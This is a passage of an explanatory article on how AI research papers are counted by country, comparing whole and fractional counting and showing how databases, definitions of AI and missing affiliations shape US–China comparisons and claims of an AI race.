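# Counting Internationally Coauthored AI Papers: Whole and Fractional Methods, US–China Collaboration and Claims of an AI Race

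## What a national count of AI papers measures

A national count of AI papers tallies scholarly articles about artificial intelligence by the countries where their authors work. Governments and think tanks use these counts to judge which country leads in AI research, most often when comparing the United States with China. A paper is easy to assign when all its authors work in one country. If three authors work at universities in the United States and one at a university in China, it is less clear which country should get credit for the paper.

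If three quarters of a paper's authors work in the United States and the rest in China, there are several defensible ways to count it. It could count as one paper for each country, because people in both took part, or as three quarters of a paper for the United States and one quarter for China. Someone might even credit it to the United States alone, because most of the authors work there. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, counted about 258,000 AI publications worldwide in 2024. Over that many papers, the choice of rule can change national totals considerably.

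### What the record of a paper contains

Analysts make these counts from bibliographic records, the database entries that describe each paper, without reading the papers themselves. The National Science Board's *Discovery* (2025), a US government report on research activity, takes its records from Scopus, a database owned by the publisher Elsevier. Each record holds the article's title, authors, authors' institutions, list of references, journal, identifying number and year.

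National counts assign a paper to countries by the addresses of its authors' affiliations, the institutions they name on the paper. An affiliation shows where an author works, not the author's nationality. According to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026), people on temporary visas earned 61 percent of the doctorates that American universities awarded in computer and information sciences in 2024. If a Chinese citizen studying in California writes a paper with an American supervisor at the same university, the paper counts only as American. Affiliations can also mislead about where authors work, because, as the National Science Board warns, some authors hold honorary posts and others have moved.

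A coauthored paper has more than one author. Under the glossary in *Publications Output*, from the US National Science Foundation's statistical office (NCSES), a coauthorship is international when the authors' addresses are in two or more countries. Such a paper is a joint paper, and the invented four-author paper is a US–China joint paper. A paper by four Chinese citizens who all work in Boston would not be a joint paper.

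A citation is an entry in a paper's reference list that points to earlier work. Databases count the citations to each paper, and the total gives a rough idea of how much other researchers have used it. A highly cited paper is one whose total passes a stated threshold for its field and year. Papers are compared within a field and year because older papers have had longer to collect citations and researchers in some fields cite more than those in others. The threshold varies, so "highly cited" can describe very different sets of papers. The National Science Board uses the top 1 percent, while the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University often uses the top 10 percent.

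### Whole and fractional counting

Whole counting gives one full credit to every country that has at least one author address on a paper. A paper with American and Chinese addresses adds 1 to each country's total, however many authors each side has.

Fractional counting divides one credit per paper among the contributing countries. The literature contains many variants of this method. If the credit is divided by author, the invented paper adds 0.75 to the American total and 0.25 to the Chinese total.

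Whole counting is also called full counting or integer counting. According to NCSES, whole counting assesses participation, meaning whether a country took part in a paper at all, while fractional counting aims to assess contribution, meaning the country's share of the work. Fractional credits add up to the number of papers in the world, but whole credits add up to more because every joint paper is counted at least twice. For 2018, NCSES gives the United States 423,000 publications across all of science and engineering by fractional counting and 549,000 by whole counting, a 30 percent difference from the same database.

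Whole and fractional counts can both be correct because they measure different things. A whole count measures participation, which is nearly a matter of fact: a paper either lists an address in China or does not. A fractional count estimates contribution. Splitting a four-author paper 0.75 to 0.25 between two countries assumes that the authors did equal amounts of work, and the publication record doesn't show who had the idea or ran the experiments. CSET says it uses whole counting, which credits each country in full, because it cannot directly observe how much each coauthor contributed.

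The National Science Board uses fractional counting to measure output, because this avoids double-counting joint papers and keeps countries that collaborate heavily from looking more productive than they are. It uses whole counting to measure international collaboration, and it cautions that the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

Most readers will meet whole counts of AI papers first. Stanford HAI uses whole counting, and its footnote gives an example much like the invented one, in which a paper with two authors in the United States and one in China counts once for each country. Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025), a public chart that draws on CSET's data, also uses whole counts, with a US–Japan paper as its example. A reader who goes from the Board's output figures to either of these switches counting rules, and will probably not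 notice without reading the notes.

Whole and fractional counting give the same result for any paper whose addresses are all in one country. They differ only on internationally coauthored papers, which affect the US and Chinese counts unequally. The National Science Board found that, across all of science and engineering in 2024, 41 percent of articles with an American author had a coauthor in another country, compared with 16 percent of articles with a Chinese author.

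### Why governments count papers, and what papers leave out

US law requires the National Science Board to report to the President and Congress on science and engineering every even-numbered year, and the report regularly uses publications as a measure. The Board treats publications and patents as indicators of knowledge spillovers, in which one person's ideas lead other people to new ones. CSET observes that governments and policy researchers have turned to research output as technology competition between the United States and China has intensified.

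Another, more practical reason is probably that papers are easy to count. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI cannot be counted as easily as planes and missiles. Papers, however, are public and carry dates and addresses, so anyone with access to a database can add them up.

Even as a measure of research, gross counts of papers are easy to misinterpret. The National Science Board attributes this partly to differences between countries in how they divide research money among companies, government laboratories and universities, which fields they favour, and how they reward researchers for publishing. It also cites the more recent problem of paper mills, businesses that produce fraudulent articles and sell places on the author list. Their output reportedly doubles every year and a half. Partly for this reason,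 the Board publishes shares of highly cited articles alongside its totals.

Paper counts measure technology even less directly. CSET describes research as one input to innovation, and warns that paper counts are especially incomplete in areas where armed forces or companies do most of the work, because both publish less. AI is now one of those areas. For 2024, Stanford HAI attributes 17.8 percent of AI publications to China and 7.3 percent to the United States, but it could not identify a country for 39 percent, so both shares are uncertain. Although China's share of publications is larger, Stanford HAI lists more notable AI models from the United States for 2025, 50 compared with China's 30. "Notable" means that the research group Epoch AI selected the model by hand for advancing the state of the art, for historical importance or for high citation rates.

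These figures are consistent because papers and notable models come mostly from different kinds of institutions. Universities wrote 68 percent of the 2024 AI publications whose authors' institutions Stanford HAI could identify, while companies made 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025. A model counts toward every country where one of its authors works, so a model with authors in two countries can appear in both totals, as a paper can under whole counting.

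Companies also withhold much of what they know about the systems they do release. Stanford HAI reports that developers released 80 of those 95 models without their training code, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts, such as the size of the training data, about several of their most resource-intensive systems. A company that publishes no papers adds nothing to its country's total, however good its models are. The count also misses secret military research, and nobody outside the governments concerned can say how much including it would change the national totals.

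Paper counts also don't measure computing power. The United States has 5,427 data centres by Stanford HAI's count, more than ten times as many as any other country, though this measure is crude because it ignores their size. Paper counts don't cover chip manufacturing either, where a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip for both American and Chinese developers. CSET therefore considers patents, investment, market shares and companies' capabilities as well as papers when it judges overall national strength.

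### The race narrative and the four questions

A race narrative is an account of AI development as a contest between nations that one of them will win. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls it the "arms race frame", in which one nation's gain is another's loss. People who use the narrative disagree about what counts as winning. Some say it means reaching artificial general intelligence, a system that could do most mental work at least as well as the most capable people. Others would call it victory if the world ran on American chips and software, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts. People can tell this story whether or not a race is happening, and *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) weighs the risks of the narrative alongside those of an actual race. Rendall and colleagues argue that the narrative has taken hold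 in the United States, but that China does not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence. A paper count becomes part of the narrative when somebody uses it to show who is winning. CSET declines to use its own counts that way and offers them as one piece of evidence among many.

Whole counting credits a joint paper to both countries. Whether this exaggerates or hides the competition between them depends on which figure is meant, because a comparison of two totals contains several. Suppose one country has 300 papers and another has 200. The first country ranks ahead, the absolute gap is 100 papers, and the ratio is 1.5. If 50 of the papers have authors in both countries, the two have produced 450 different papers, although their totals add up to 500. A new counting rule might change one of these figures but not another. A claim that whole counting "inflates" a country's lead may refer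 to the gap or the ratio, and could be right about one and wrong about the other.

The question therefore divides into four, each of which can have its own answer:

1. Does whole counting change the absolute gap between two countries, that is, the number of papers by which one leads the other?

2. Does it change the ratio between their totals?

3. Can it change which country comes first, or the year in which one overtakes the other? The National Science Board, counting fractionally, dates China's overtaking of the United States in science and engineering publications to 2017, and a whole count of the same records need not give the same year.

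4. Does it conceal how much of the two countries' output is the same work?

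## Choosing the papers and placing them in countries

Before dividing credit for joint papers, an analyst has to decide which papers to count and find out where their authors worked. Both steps can greatly change a national comparison. Among papers published since 2010, the share with a Chinese address is little more than half the American share in one plausible corpus and over three times the American share in another.

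### Databases and languages

Most counts start from one of three databases. Scopus and Web of Science charge for access and concentrate on established journals. OpenAlex is free, is run by a nonprofit, and also includes preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) used Scopus, but Stanford HAI has used OpenAlex for the index since 2025, so the earlier and later figures don't form a single series.

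Commercial databases such as Web of Science and Scopus overrepresent Western and English-language research, according to *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (Zheng, Miao and colleagues, 2025). OpenAlex covers more non-Western and non-English research, but unevenly. In its records, China's English-language output rises to about the American level by 2011 and then falls steeply until 2016. Web of Science and Scopus do not show this pattern.

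Zheng and colleagues tested two explanations. The first was that OpenAlex had mistakenly placed foreign institutions in China. They took the 301 Chinese institutions that had papers in 2011 but none in 2016, checked the 50 largest by hand, and found that all 50 were in China. The evidence supported the second explanation, that OpenAlex had lost some of its sources. About 41 percent of China's 2011 papers came from journals that had disappeared from OpenAlex by 2016. Of the papers in those journals, 92 percent had come from the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the largest bibliographic database in China. The team suspects that CNKI tightened access for overseas users and that OpenAlex's automated collection stopped working.

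Most of these papers were not in English. OpenAlex identifies a paper's language from its title and abstract, which Chinese journals often supply in English. When the team read a sample of CNKI papers that OpenAlex had labelled English, 99 percent were in Chinese.

In OpenAlex's data from 2000 onwards, China draws level with the United States in 2011 and then falls far behind, but neither event happened. This error affects any claim about when China overtook the United States. It doesn't affect recent years, because from 2016 OpenAlex's figures for China's English-language output almost match those in the other two databases. Zheng and colleagues suggest filtering out the CNKI records, which analysts can recognise by their web addresses. They also found that OpenAlex had kept only the first author of some CNKI papers. If a missing coauthor worked in another country, the paper would be wrongly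 counted as domestic.

CSET's merged corpus combines several databases and removes duplicates. CSET deliberately included CNKI and warned that its counts of AI research might therefore differ from other people's. *Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023) lists both CNKI and Web of Science among the corpus's sources. CSET's later *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* still includes Web of Science but not CNKI. The *Documentation* from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which publishes CSET's data, now lists five sources, with neither CNKI nor Web of Science among them, and advises particular caution with figures on Chinese organisations and authors.

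These changes affect public charts. The October 2025 version of Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2025) described its data as covering English- and Chinese-language publications. Six months later, according to the notes to the 2026 version, the data covered only articles with an English title or abstract, and many Chinese journals were missing. Anyone who joined the two versions would be combining data with the same title but different descriptions of what it covers.

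The merged corpus now also includes OpenAlex, so any agreement between CSET's and Stanford HAI's figures is weaker confirmation than it would be if they came from separate sets of records.

A count also needs a rule for duplicates and dates, because the same work can appear as a preprint, a conference paper and a journal article, perhaps in different years. ETO treats two records as one article if they match on two of four items (title, abstract, references and the article's identifying number), or on one of those plus the year or the authors' surnames. It then uses the earliest year. A database with other rules will put some papers in different years. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026), a study of German universities and institutes, found that such differences in dating were one reason the two databases gave different sets of papers for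 the same journals and years.

### What counts as an AI paper

The three main ways to pick out the AI papers in a database are to search for keywords, use the database's subject labels, or train a classifier, a program that learns from papers people have already labelled.

The simplest way to choose the papers is by keyword. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) began with 364 candidate terms from earlier studies, removed the vague ones, and searched Scopus for the remaining 203. The search found 5.2 million papers published since 2000. About half of them came from five terms: "neural network", "machine learning", "artificial intelligence", "image processing" and "deep learning". Dropping "image processing", which also appears in work that uses no AI, could remove several hundred thousand papers.

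Choosing papers by subject label means relying on someone else's definition of the field. OECD.AI, the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, counts a paper if OpenAlex labels it "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning", according to its *OpenAlex Methodological note*. It leaves out papers labelled only "computer vision" or "natural language processing", so it calls its results conservative.

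CSET trained its classifier on papers from arXiv, a preprint site where authors label their own papers and volunteer editors correct the labels. On test papers from arXiv, 89 percent of those the classifier marked as AI carried an AI label (its precision), and it found 87 percent of the papers with an AI label (its recall).

Schoeberl and colleagues compared four methods for identifying AI papers, using the same 72.6 million publications from 2010 or later. One method used clusters of papers that cite one another, and counted every paper in a cluster as AI if most of them were. They also checked how many papers from leading AI conferences each method found, since a good method should find nearly all of them.

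| Method | AI papers found | With a Chinese address | With a US address | China-to-US ratio | Top-conference papers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 2.49 million | 44% | 13% | 3.4 | 50% |
| Subject labels | 2.72 million | 41% | 13% | 3.2 | 44% |
| Trained classifier | 2.71 million | 38% | 14% | 2.7 | 81% |
| Citation clusters | 1.73 million | 35% | 13% | 2.7 | 76% |

The American share hardly changes between methods, while the Chinese share varies by nine percentage points. Language probably explains much of that variation. The keyword search used 35 Chinese terms alongside 104 English ones, and 26 percent of the papers it found had a Chinese title or abstract. For the citation clusters the figure was 16 percent. The other two methods fall in between, and ranking all four by this figure gives the same order as ranking them by China's share. China leads under every method,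 but the size of its lead depends on which one is used.

The methods differ far more in which papers they select than their totals suggest. Together, the four methods selected about five million papers, but only 595,000 appeared in all four selections. The classifier did best on the conference papers, but this result somewhat overstates its performance because many of those papers were also in its training data.

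Restricting which papers are counted can reverse the ranking of the United States and China. Of the 88,305 papers in Schoeberl and colleagues' set from top AI conferences, 45 percent had an American address and 25 percent a Chinese one, which puts the United States well ahead over the period the set covers. Counting every publication that mentions neural networks instead puts China ahead by a factor of three.

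Totals for a single year differ just as widely. Digital Science's *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025), which uses the Dimensions database, gives a world total of 60,000 AI publications for 2024, while Stanford HAI's total is about 258,000.

Studies using the same database can report very different shares. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) used OpenAlex with fractional counting and put China's share at nearly 36 percent by 2025, about twice Stanford HAI's 17.8 percent for 2024. The counting rule is unlikely to explain a difference this large. The definition of AI and the treatment of papers with no known country are more likely explanations. Stanford HAI's figures cover English-language AI papers within computer science, and it uses the CSO Classifier, which assigns computer science topics from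 a paper's title and abstract.

### How a paper gets a country

Bibliographic databases seldom list a country for a paper. According to *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* (2026), OpenAlex extracts the text of each author's affiliation, and a trained model matches it to an entry in the Research Organization Registry, a public list of research institutions. OpenAlex then takes the country code from that entry. If the text is missing or the match fails, the author may have no country, and a wrong match may give the wrong country.

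When a paper lists no affiliation, a database can leave the field blank or infer one. Stanford HAI notes that it takes some affiliations from the author's most recent publications, so a researcher who has just moved from Shanghai to Seattle may be given a Chinese address for work done in the United States. ETO assigns no organisation if none of its sources lists one. It ties affiliations to the article rather than the author, so when a professor moves from Georgetown to Oxford, the earlier papers stay with Georgetown.

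Some researchers hold posts in two countries and list both. If a researcher with posts in the US and China writes a paper alone, whole counting adds 1 to each country, and the paper counts as a US–China joint paper although nobody collaborated. OECD.AI warns that measures of collaboration between institutions may be too high for countries where double affiliations are common.

Databases can also add affiliations by mistake. Augustyn (2024), in *Issue with affiliation assignments and name disamgibuation*, a post on OpenAlex's user forum, described a paper with 340 authors, many of whom had 53 affiliations each in OpenAlex. The paper itself listed one affiliation for the lead author. The 53 were probably the institutions of the whole group. If so, a whole count would not be affected, because each country would still get one credit. A fractional count by author would be wrong, because it would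 spread every author's share over institutions where they did not work.

Analysts also have to decide what counts as a country. ETO defines a country as any place with its own code in ISO 3166-1, the international standard for country codes, which has separate codes for Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. Stanford HAI also lists Hong Kong separately from China, both for notable models and in its list of the 100 most-cited papers. Under this convention, a paper by authors in Beijing and Hong Kong is an international collaboration, and one by authors in Boston and Hong Kong is not a US–China joint paper.

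Someone who prefers to include Hong Kong with China can't just add the two whole counts. If 100 papers have a mainland address, 20 have a Hong Kong address, and 8 papers have both, the counts add up to 120, but there are only 112 different papers. The analyst has to recount from the records. The same is true when combining the member states of the European Union. Fractional credits can be added directly because they don't count any paper twice.

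### The missing countries in the AI Index 2026

Most of these problems affect Stanford HAI's shares for 2024. It lists 39.25 percent with no known country, China with 17.76 percent, the rest of the world with 17.10, Europe with 11.05, India with 7.55 and the United States with 7.29.

The six shares add up to exactly 100%, although in a whole count joint papers should push the total above 100%. In Schoeberl and colleagues' conference set, the shares for the United States, China, the European Union and unknown add up to 103% before any other country is included. Stanford HAI therefore most likely divided by the total number of credits instead of the number of papers, though it could also have calculated the rest of the world's share as the remainder.

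Suppose that 50 of 100 papers come only from China, 30 only from the United States and 20 from both. Whole counting gives China 70 credits and the United States 50, for a total of 120.

| Divided by | China | United States | Sum | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 papers | 70% | 50% | 120% | 20 points | 1.4 |
| 120 credits | 58.3% | 41.7% | 100% | 16.7 points | 1.4 |

The ratio and the ranking stay the same, and the gap narrows a little. A careful reader can infer from a sum of 120 percent that some papers are in both totals, but shares that add up to 100 percent look separate, which hides the 20 joint papers. The true proportion of 2024 papers in the AI Index with a Chinese address is therefore probably somewhat above 17.8 percent, and the true American proportion is probably somewhat above its published figure too.

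The 39 percent of papers with no known country matter more. If they are left out and the rest are rescaled, China's share becomes 17.76 ÷ 60.75, or about 29 percent, and the American share becomes about 12 percent. China's lead grows from 10.5 to 17.2 percentage points, but its share is still 2.4 times the American one. This assumes that the missing papers divide between countries just as the known ones do.

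Whether a paper's addresses are missing depends heavily on its publisher. Jahn (2025), in *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, examined 13.5 million journal articles and found that 95 percent of those from 2023 had an institution in OpenAlex, against 61 percent of those from 2025. Elsevier was the worst affected, with an institution listed for only 6.3 percent of its 2025 articles in the newest version of the database. Jahn thinks this is probably because Elsevier and Springer Nature do not pass affiliations to Crossref, the organisation that collects publishers' records, while Wiley does. Technical problems at OpenAlex seem to have made the gaps worse. Crossref has affiliations for only about one in three journal articles from 2023 and 2024.

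If Chinese and American researchers use different publishers, gaps like these will remove more papers from one country than from the other. Jahn looked at publishers and years, not countries, so it is unclear which country would lose more. The articles also came from journals in a Swedish library agreement, not specifically from AI.

Other evidence is mixed on whether missing addresses hide more American or Chinese papers. Schoeberl and colleagues found no country for 35 percent of arXiv papers, compared with 13 percent of top-conference papers. American addresses on arXiv outnumbered Chinese ones by 25 percent to 9, so the AI preprints with missing addresses may well lean American. But Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which missing data left Chinese institutions notably underrepresented in OpenAlex. The gaps also vary by field and year. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among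 Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) found no institution for just 2.8 percent of first authors in its biomedical sample, while *Frontlines and faultlines* (2026) found no country for 60 to 64 percent of all OpenAlex works in each year from 2000 to 2005.

To show how much the missing papers could matter, the table below keeps the published shares and divides the missing papers in three ways. The first uses the same proportions as the known papers, and the other two are invented to show the range.

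| Missing papers assumed to be | China | United States | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the known papers (29% Chinese, 12% American) | 29.2% | 12.0% | 17.2 points | 2.4 |
| 20% Chinese, 20% American | 25.6% | 15.1% | 10.5 points | 1.7 |
| 40% Chinese, 10% American | 33.5% | 11.2% | 22.2 points | 3.0 |

China would probably still rank first if the missing papers were included. The United States would draw level only if its share of the missing papers were about 27 percentage points higher than China's, and its share of the known papers is 17 points lower. The size of China's lead is far less certain, so the ratio of 2.4 from these data is probably best treated as a rough middle value.

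Trends are even less reliable. The American share of papers fell by 3 percentage points between 2023 and 2024, but the share with no known country jumped in the same year, which Stanford HAI attributes to changes in the coverage of the records. The American share of citations barely changed. Some of the fall may therefore come from American papers whose country was not recorded, rather than from Americans writing fewer papers.

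OECD.AI has a similar gap. It reports that OpenAlex has information about authors' institutions for about 51 percent of its AI publications, and that OECD.AI's collaboration figures may be too low as a result. Joint papers are especially affected because the database needs addresses in at least two countries to recognise them. If an American and a Chinese author write a paper and the database has only the Chinese address, whole counting credits China but not the United States, and fractional counting gives China full credit instead of half. Under either method, the paper no longer appears as joint work.

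*Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* examined the papers with no country and concluded that they did not meaningfully affect its findings. That study asked a different question, however, and the effect of such papers needs to be checked separately for each count.

OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) announced that OpenAlex had restored institution data for about 20 million works and still had to repair missing country codes. The same query for 2024 could therefore now return different national shares than it did before.

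### What to record at each step

CSET's *Studying tech competition through research output* advises analysts to be open about their sources and to treat any single finding as provisional. For a national count of AI papers, that means writing down enough for someone else to repeat the count:

- The database, the date of the query or snapshot, and the languages it covers. "CSET data" or "OpenAlex" without a date can refer to several different corpora.
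- The types of document included, the rule for merging duplicates, and the year assigned to a paper that appeared more than once.
- The definition of AI, with the full list of keywords or labels or the version of the classifier. It helps to test the method on papers that should obviously be included, such as those from leading AI conferences, and to publish the share it finds.
- The source of each country, in particular whether it comes from the paper or from an inference about the author, and how the count treats double affiliations, Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.
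- Four totals: all papers, papers with no known country, papers with addresses in more than one country, and credits. With these, a reader can calculate shares of papers or shares of credits, and can see how much of the result rests on guesses about missing addresses. ETO, for example, includes papers without affiliations in its world totals but may leave them out of its country figures, so dividing one by the other would make every country's share too small.

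## Dividing a joint paper between countries

After assigning each paper to one or more countries, an analyst needs a rule that turns a joint paper's list of authors and addresses into credits. Gauffriau (2020), in *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018*, found 32 such rules, only three of which appeared in four or more research evaluations. National counts of AI papers usually use whole counting or split the credit equally among authors. But "fractional" can also mean several other rules, and a country's credit for one joint paper can be anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on the rule.

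### One paper under eight rules

Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, use the example of an invented paper with five authors and five addresses. Authors 1 and 2 work at the same organisation in country 1, and author 2 lists two addresses there. Authors 3 and 4 share one address at an organisation in country 2. Author 5 has two posts, one at a different organisation in country 2 and one in country 3. Author 1 is the first author, and author 4 is the corresponding author, whom readers contact about the paper.

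| Method | Credit to a country | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 1 if the paper lists any address there | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Country-level fractional | 1 ÷ number of countries | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Organisation-level fractional | organisations there ÷ all organisations | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Address-level fractional | addresses there ÷ all addresses | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
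| Author-level fractional | authors there ÷ all authors | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| First author | 1 if the first author works there, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Corresponding author | 1 if the corresponding author works there, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Modified fractional (k = 2) | square root of the author-level credit | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.32 |

The last row is not part of Waltman and van Eck's example. It applies a newer rule, which comes up again below.

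The address-level and author-level rules give country 2 different credits because authors 3 and 4 share an address, so they make up two of the five authors but only one of the five addresses. The author-level rule splits author 5's fifth of the paper equally between countries 2 and 3, so country 2 receives (1 + 1 + 0.5) ÷ 5 = 0.50.

Official statistics usually use author-level counting. The National Science Board uses it for national output, and OECD.AI uses it for the fractional count it offers alongside its whole count. The *OpenAlex Methodological note* gives the example of a paper with four authors at American institutions, one at a Chinese institution and one at a French one. The United States receives 4/6 of the paper, and China and France receive 1/6 each. Country-level counting would give each country a third, doubling China's credit and halving the American one. Both results are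 called "fractional counts", so a reader can't tell from the term alone which method was used.

Hung, who follows OECD.AI's rule, points out that the rule does not fully settle how to count an author with posts in both the United States and China. Waltman and van Eck would give each country half of that author. Norway's research funding system instead treats each pairing of an author with an institution as a separate author share. Under *Calculation of points for academic publications*, a guide from the Norwegian research registry Cristin, a two-author paper has three author shares if one author lists two institutions. Under this rule, the five-author paper would have six shares. Country 3's credit would rise from 0.10 to 0.17, and country 1's would fall from 0.40 to 0.33.

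The terms "full counting" and "total counting" are ambiguous too. Gauffriau distinguishes whole counting, which gives each country on a paper one credit, from complete counting, which gives a country one credit for each of its authors. Egghe and Rousseau (2025), in *Mathematical reflections on modified fractional counting*, use the example of a paper with four authors from one institution, two from a second and one from a third. If the three institutions were countries, whole counting would give them 1, 1 and 1, and complete counting would give them 4, 2 and 1. Gauffriau and Larsen (2005), in *Different Outcomes of Different Counting Methods for Publications and Citations*, use "total counting" to mean whole counting, but Egghe, Rousseau and Van Hooydonk (2000), in *Methods for accrediting publications to authors or countries*, use it to mean complete counting. Anyone citing a result about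 "total counting" should check which method it refers to.

### How well equal shares match the work

Waltman and van Eck recommend the author-level or address-level rule. They consider a paper with nine authors at one organisation and one at another. The record doesn't show how much each organisation contributed, but it is reasonable to assume that the one with nine authors generally did substantially more. Splitting the credit equally between the organisations ignores this, and splitting it equally between countries has the same fault.

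They also object to the organisation-level rule on practical grounds. Authors may write "Leiden University" or "Leiden University Medical Center", and the analyst has to decide whether these are one organisation or two. If a paper lists both and one Chinese university, the Netherlands receives two thirds of the credit if the analyst counts them separately and half if the analyst merges them.

Author-level counting still assumes that all authors did the same amount of work. Donner and Vincent-Lamarre (2025) tested this in *Almost Always Unequal* with applications to two Canadian programmes for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. Applicants had to state what percentage of the work they had done on each publication, which produced 46,910 claims. On two-author papers, first authors claimed 79 percent on average and second authors 49 percent. These add up to 128 percent, so applicants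 overstated their shares. When the claims were rescaled to total 100 percent, the shares for a three-author paper were about 50 percent for the first author, 26 percent for the second and 24 percent for the third.

Donner and Vincent-Lamarre compared the claims with seven rules for dividing credit. Equal shares fitted worst, with a rank correlation of 0.40 and an average error of 32.5 percentage points. Geometric counting, in which each author receives half as much as the one before, had a correlation of 0.75 and an error of 20.2 points. The sample consists of early-career researchers judging their own work, and the comparison assumes that first authors exaggerate in the same proportion as everyone else. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the finding that first authors usually do more than an equal share seems fairly safe.

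Under geometric counting, the author in position R of N receives 2^(N−R) ÷ (2^N − 1) of the credit. For four authors, this gives 0.53, 0.27, 0.13 and 0.07. Suppose three of the four authors work in the United States and one in China. An equal split gives China 0.25 whatever the order of the names. Geometric counting gives China 0.53 if the Chinese author comes first and 0.07 if that author comes last.

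Errors of this kind partly cancel out over thousands of papers. They would cancel completely only if authors in both countries were listed first equally often relative to their numbers. NCSES describes the United States as a leader in international collaboration because American authors are so often listed first, so an equal split may give the United States somewhat too little credit. But name order is an imperfect guide to contribution, since some papers list authors alphabetically.

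Some statisticians have concluded from these difficulties that nobody should divide papers between countries. In a 2003 report quoted by Gauffriau and Larsen, the European Commission argued that there is no fair way to determine how much money, effort and expertise each country put into a paper. It considered any division "to some extent arbitrary", so it gave every country full credit. This is a good reason not to trust fractional credits to the second decimal place. It is a weaker reason to measure output by whole counting, because giving a country with one author the same credit as a country with nine is also a judgement about their contributions.

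Whole counts are easier to get because databases produce them by default. As Gauffriau explains, a search for Danish papers in Web of Science or Scopus returns every paper with at least one Danish affiliation. An author-level count requires every author's affiliation.

### Modified fractional counting

*Measuring scientific contributions with modified fractional counting* (Sivertsen, Rousseau and Zhang, 2019) proposed a compromise between whole and fractional counting. Ordinary fractional counting produces extreme differences between scientists who write alone or in small groups and those who write in large groups. The paper found that the compromise removed these differences among scientists at Norway's largest universities and made different areas of research comparable.

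The formula takes the country's share of the authors and raises it to the power 1/k:

credit = (authors in the country ÷ all authors)^(1/k), where k is at least 1

If k is 1, a country receives its author-level fractional credit. As k increases, the credit approaches 1 for every country on the paper, as in whole counting. At k = 2, the credit is the square root of the author share, so a country with two of five authors receives √0.4, or about 0.63.

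Egghe and Rousseau show that the basic idea could also lead to a different formula, in which each of the five authors receives 1/√5 and the country with two of them receives 0.89 in total. Sivertsen and colleagues instead take the square root of the country's combined share, so each extra author from the same country on a paper adds less than the one before.

The formula therefore favours countries that take part in many papers. Suppose one country supplies three authors to a single five-author paper, while another supplies one author to each of three five-author papers. Author-level counting gives each country 0.6. With k = 2, the first country receives 0.77 and the second 1.34. Whole counting favours the second country even more, giving them 1 and 3.

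Norway adopted the square root of an institution's share for its research funding, starting with publications from 2015, and multiplies the result by 1.3 when a paper has a foreign institution on it. A university that supplies four of the five author shares on an international paper receives √0.8 × 1.3, or 1.16, times the points it would have earned by writing the paper alone. This may suit a government that wants to encourage collaboration, but it makes little sense as an estimate of who did the work.

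Modified fractional counting remains in dispute. In 2024, Donner raised four possible problems, some about what the indicator measures and others about its use in research assessment and funding. Its inventors answered all four in *The motivations for and effects of modified fractional counting*. For national comparisons, its main drawback is probably that someone has to choose the parameter k, and every value gives a different ratio between the countries. The AI counts from Stanford HAI, CSET and OECD.AI do not use the method.

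### Two countries and no others

Suppose for now that only the United States and China publish papers. Let A be the number of papers with only American addresses, B the number with only Chinese addresses, and J the number with both. Whole counting gives the United States A + J and China B + J. Splitting each joint paper equally gives them A + J/2 and B + J/2.

The gap is the same under both methods:

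(B + J) − (A + J) = B − A

(B + J/2) − (A + J/2) = B − A

Whole counting adds the same amount to the US and Chinese totals for each joint paper, so joint papers can't change the gap between the two countries or which one comes first.

The way joint papers are counted changes the ratio between the two countries' totals. If the United States has 40 papers without Chinese coauthors, China has 60 without American coauthors, and 20 are joint, whole counting gives the United States 60 papers and China 80, a ratio of 1.33. Splitting each joint paper equally gives 50 and 70, a ratio of 1.40. Without the joint papers the totals are 40 and 60, and the ratio is 1.50. Adding the same number to two unequal totals always brings their ratio closer to 1, and whole counting adds the most. With 900 joint papers instead of 20, the whole counts would be 940 and 960. China would still have 20 more papers than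 the United States, but the ratio of 1.02 would make them look nearly tied.

Neither set of totals alone shows how much of the work is shared. Whole counts of 60 and 80 are compatible with any number of joint papers from 0 to 60. If there are only two countries, comparing the two sets gives the number, because each country loses half a credit per joint paper when the analyst switches from whole counting to an equal split. The American total falls by 10, so there must be 20 joint papers. Nature Index's *Frequently asked questions* describes a similar comparison. The index tracks articles in selected science journals and publishes a whole count, called Count, and an author-level fractional count, called Share. If a country's Count is much higher than its Share, the country collaborates a great deal. The comparison does not show with whom, so it can't measure US–China overlap when other countries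 are involved.

### When one side supplies more of the authors

The gap stays the same only if the two countries receive equal credit for their joint papers. Let p be China's average share of the authors on those papers. Author-level counting then gives China B + pJ and the United States A + (1 − p)J, and the gap becomes:

B − A + (2p − 1)J

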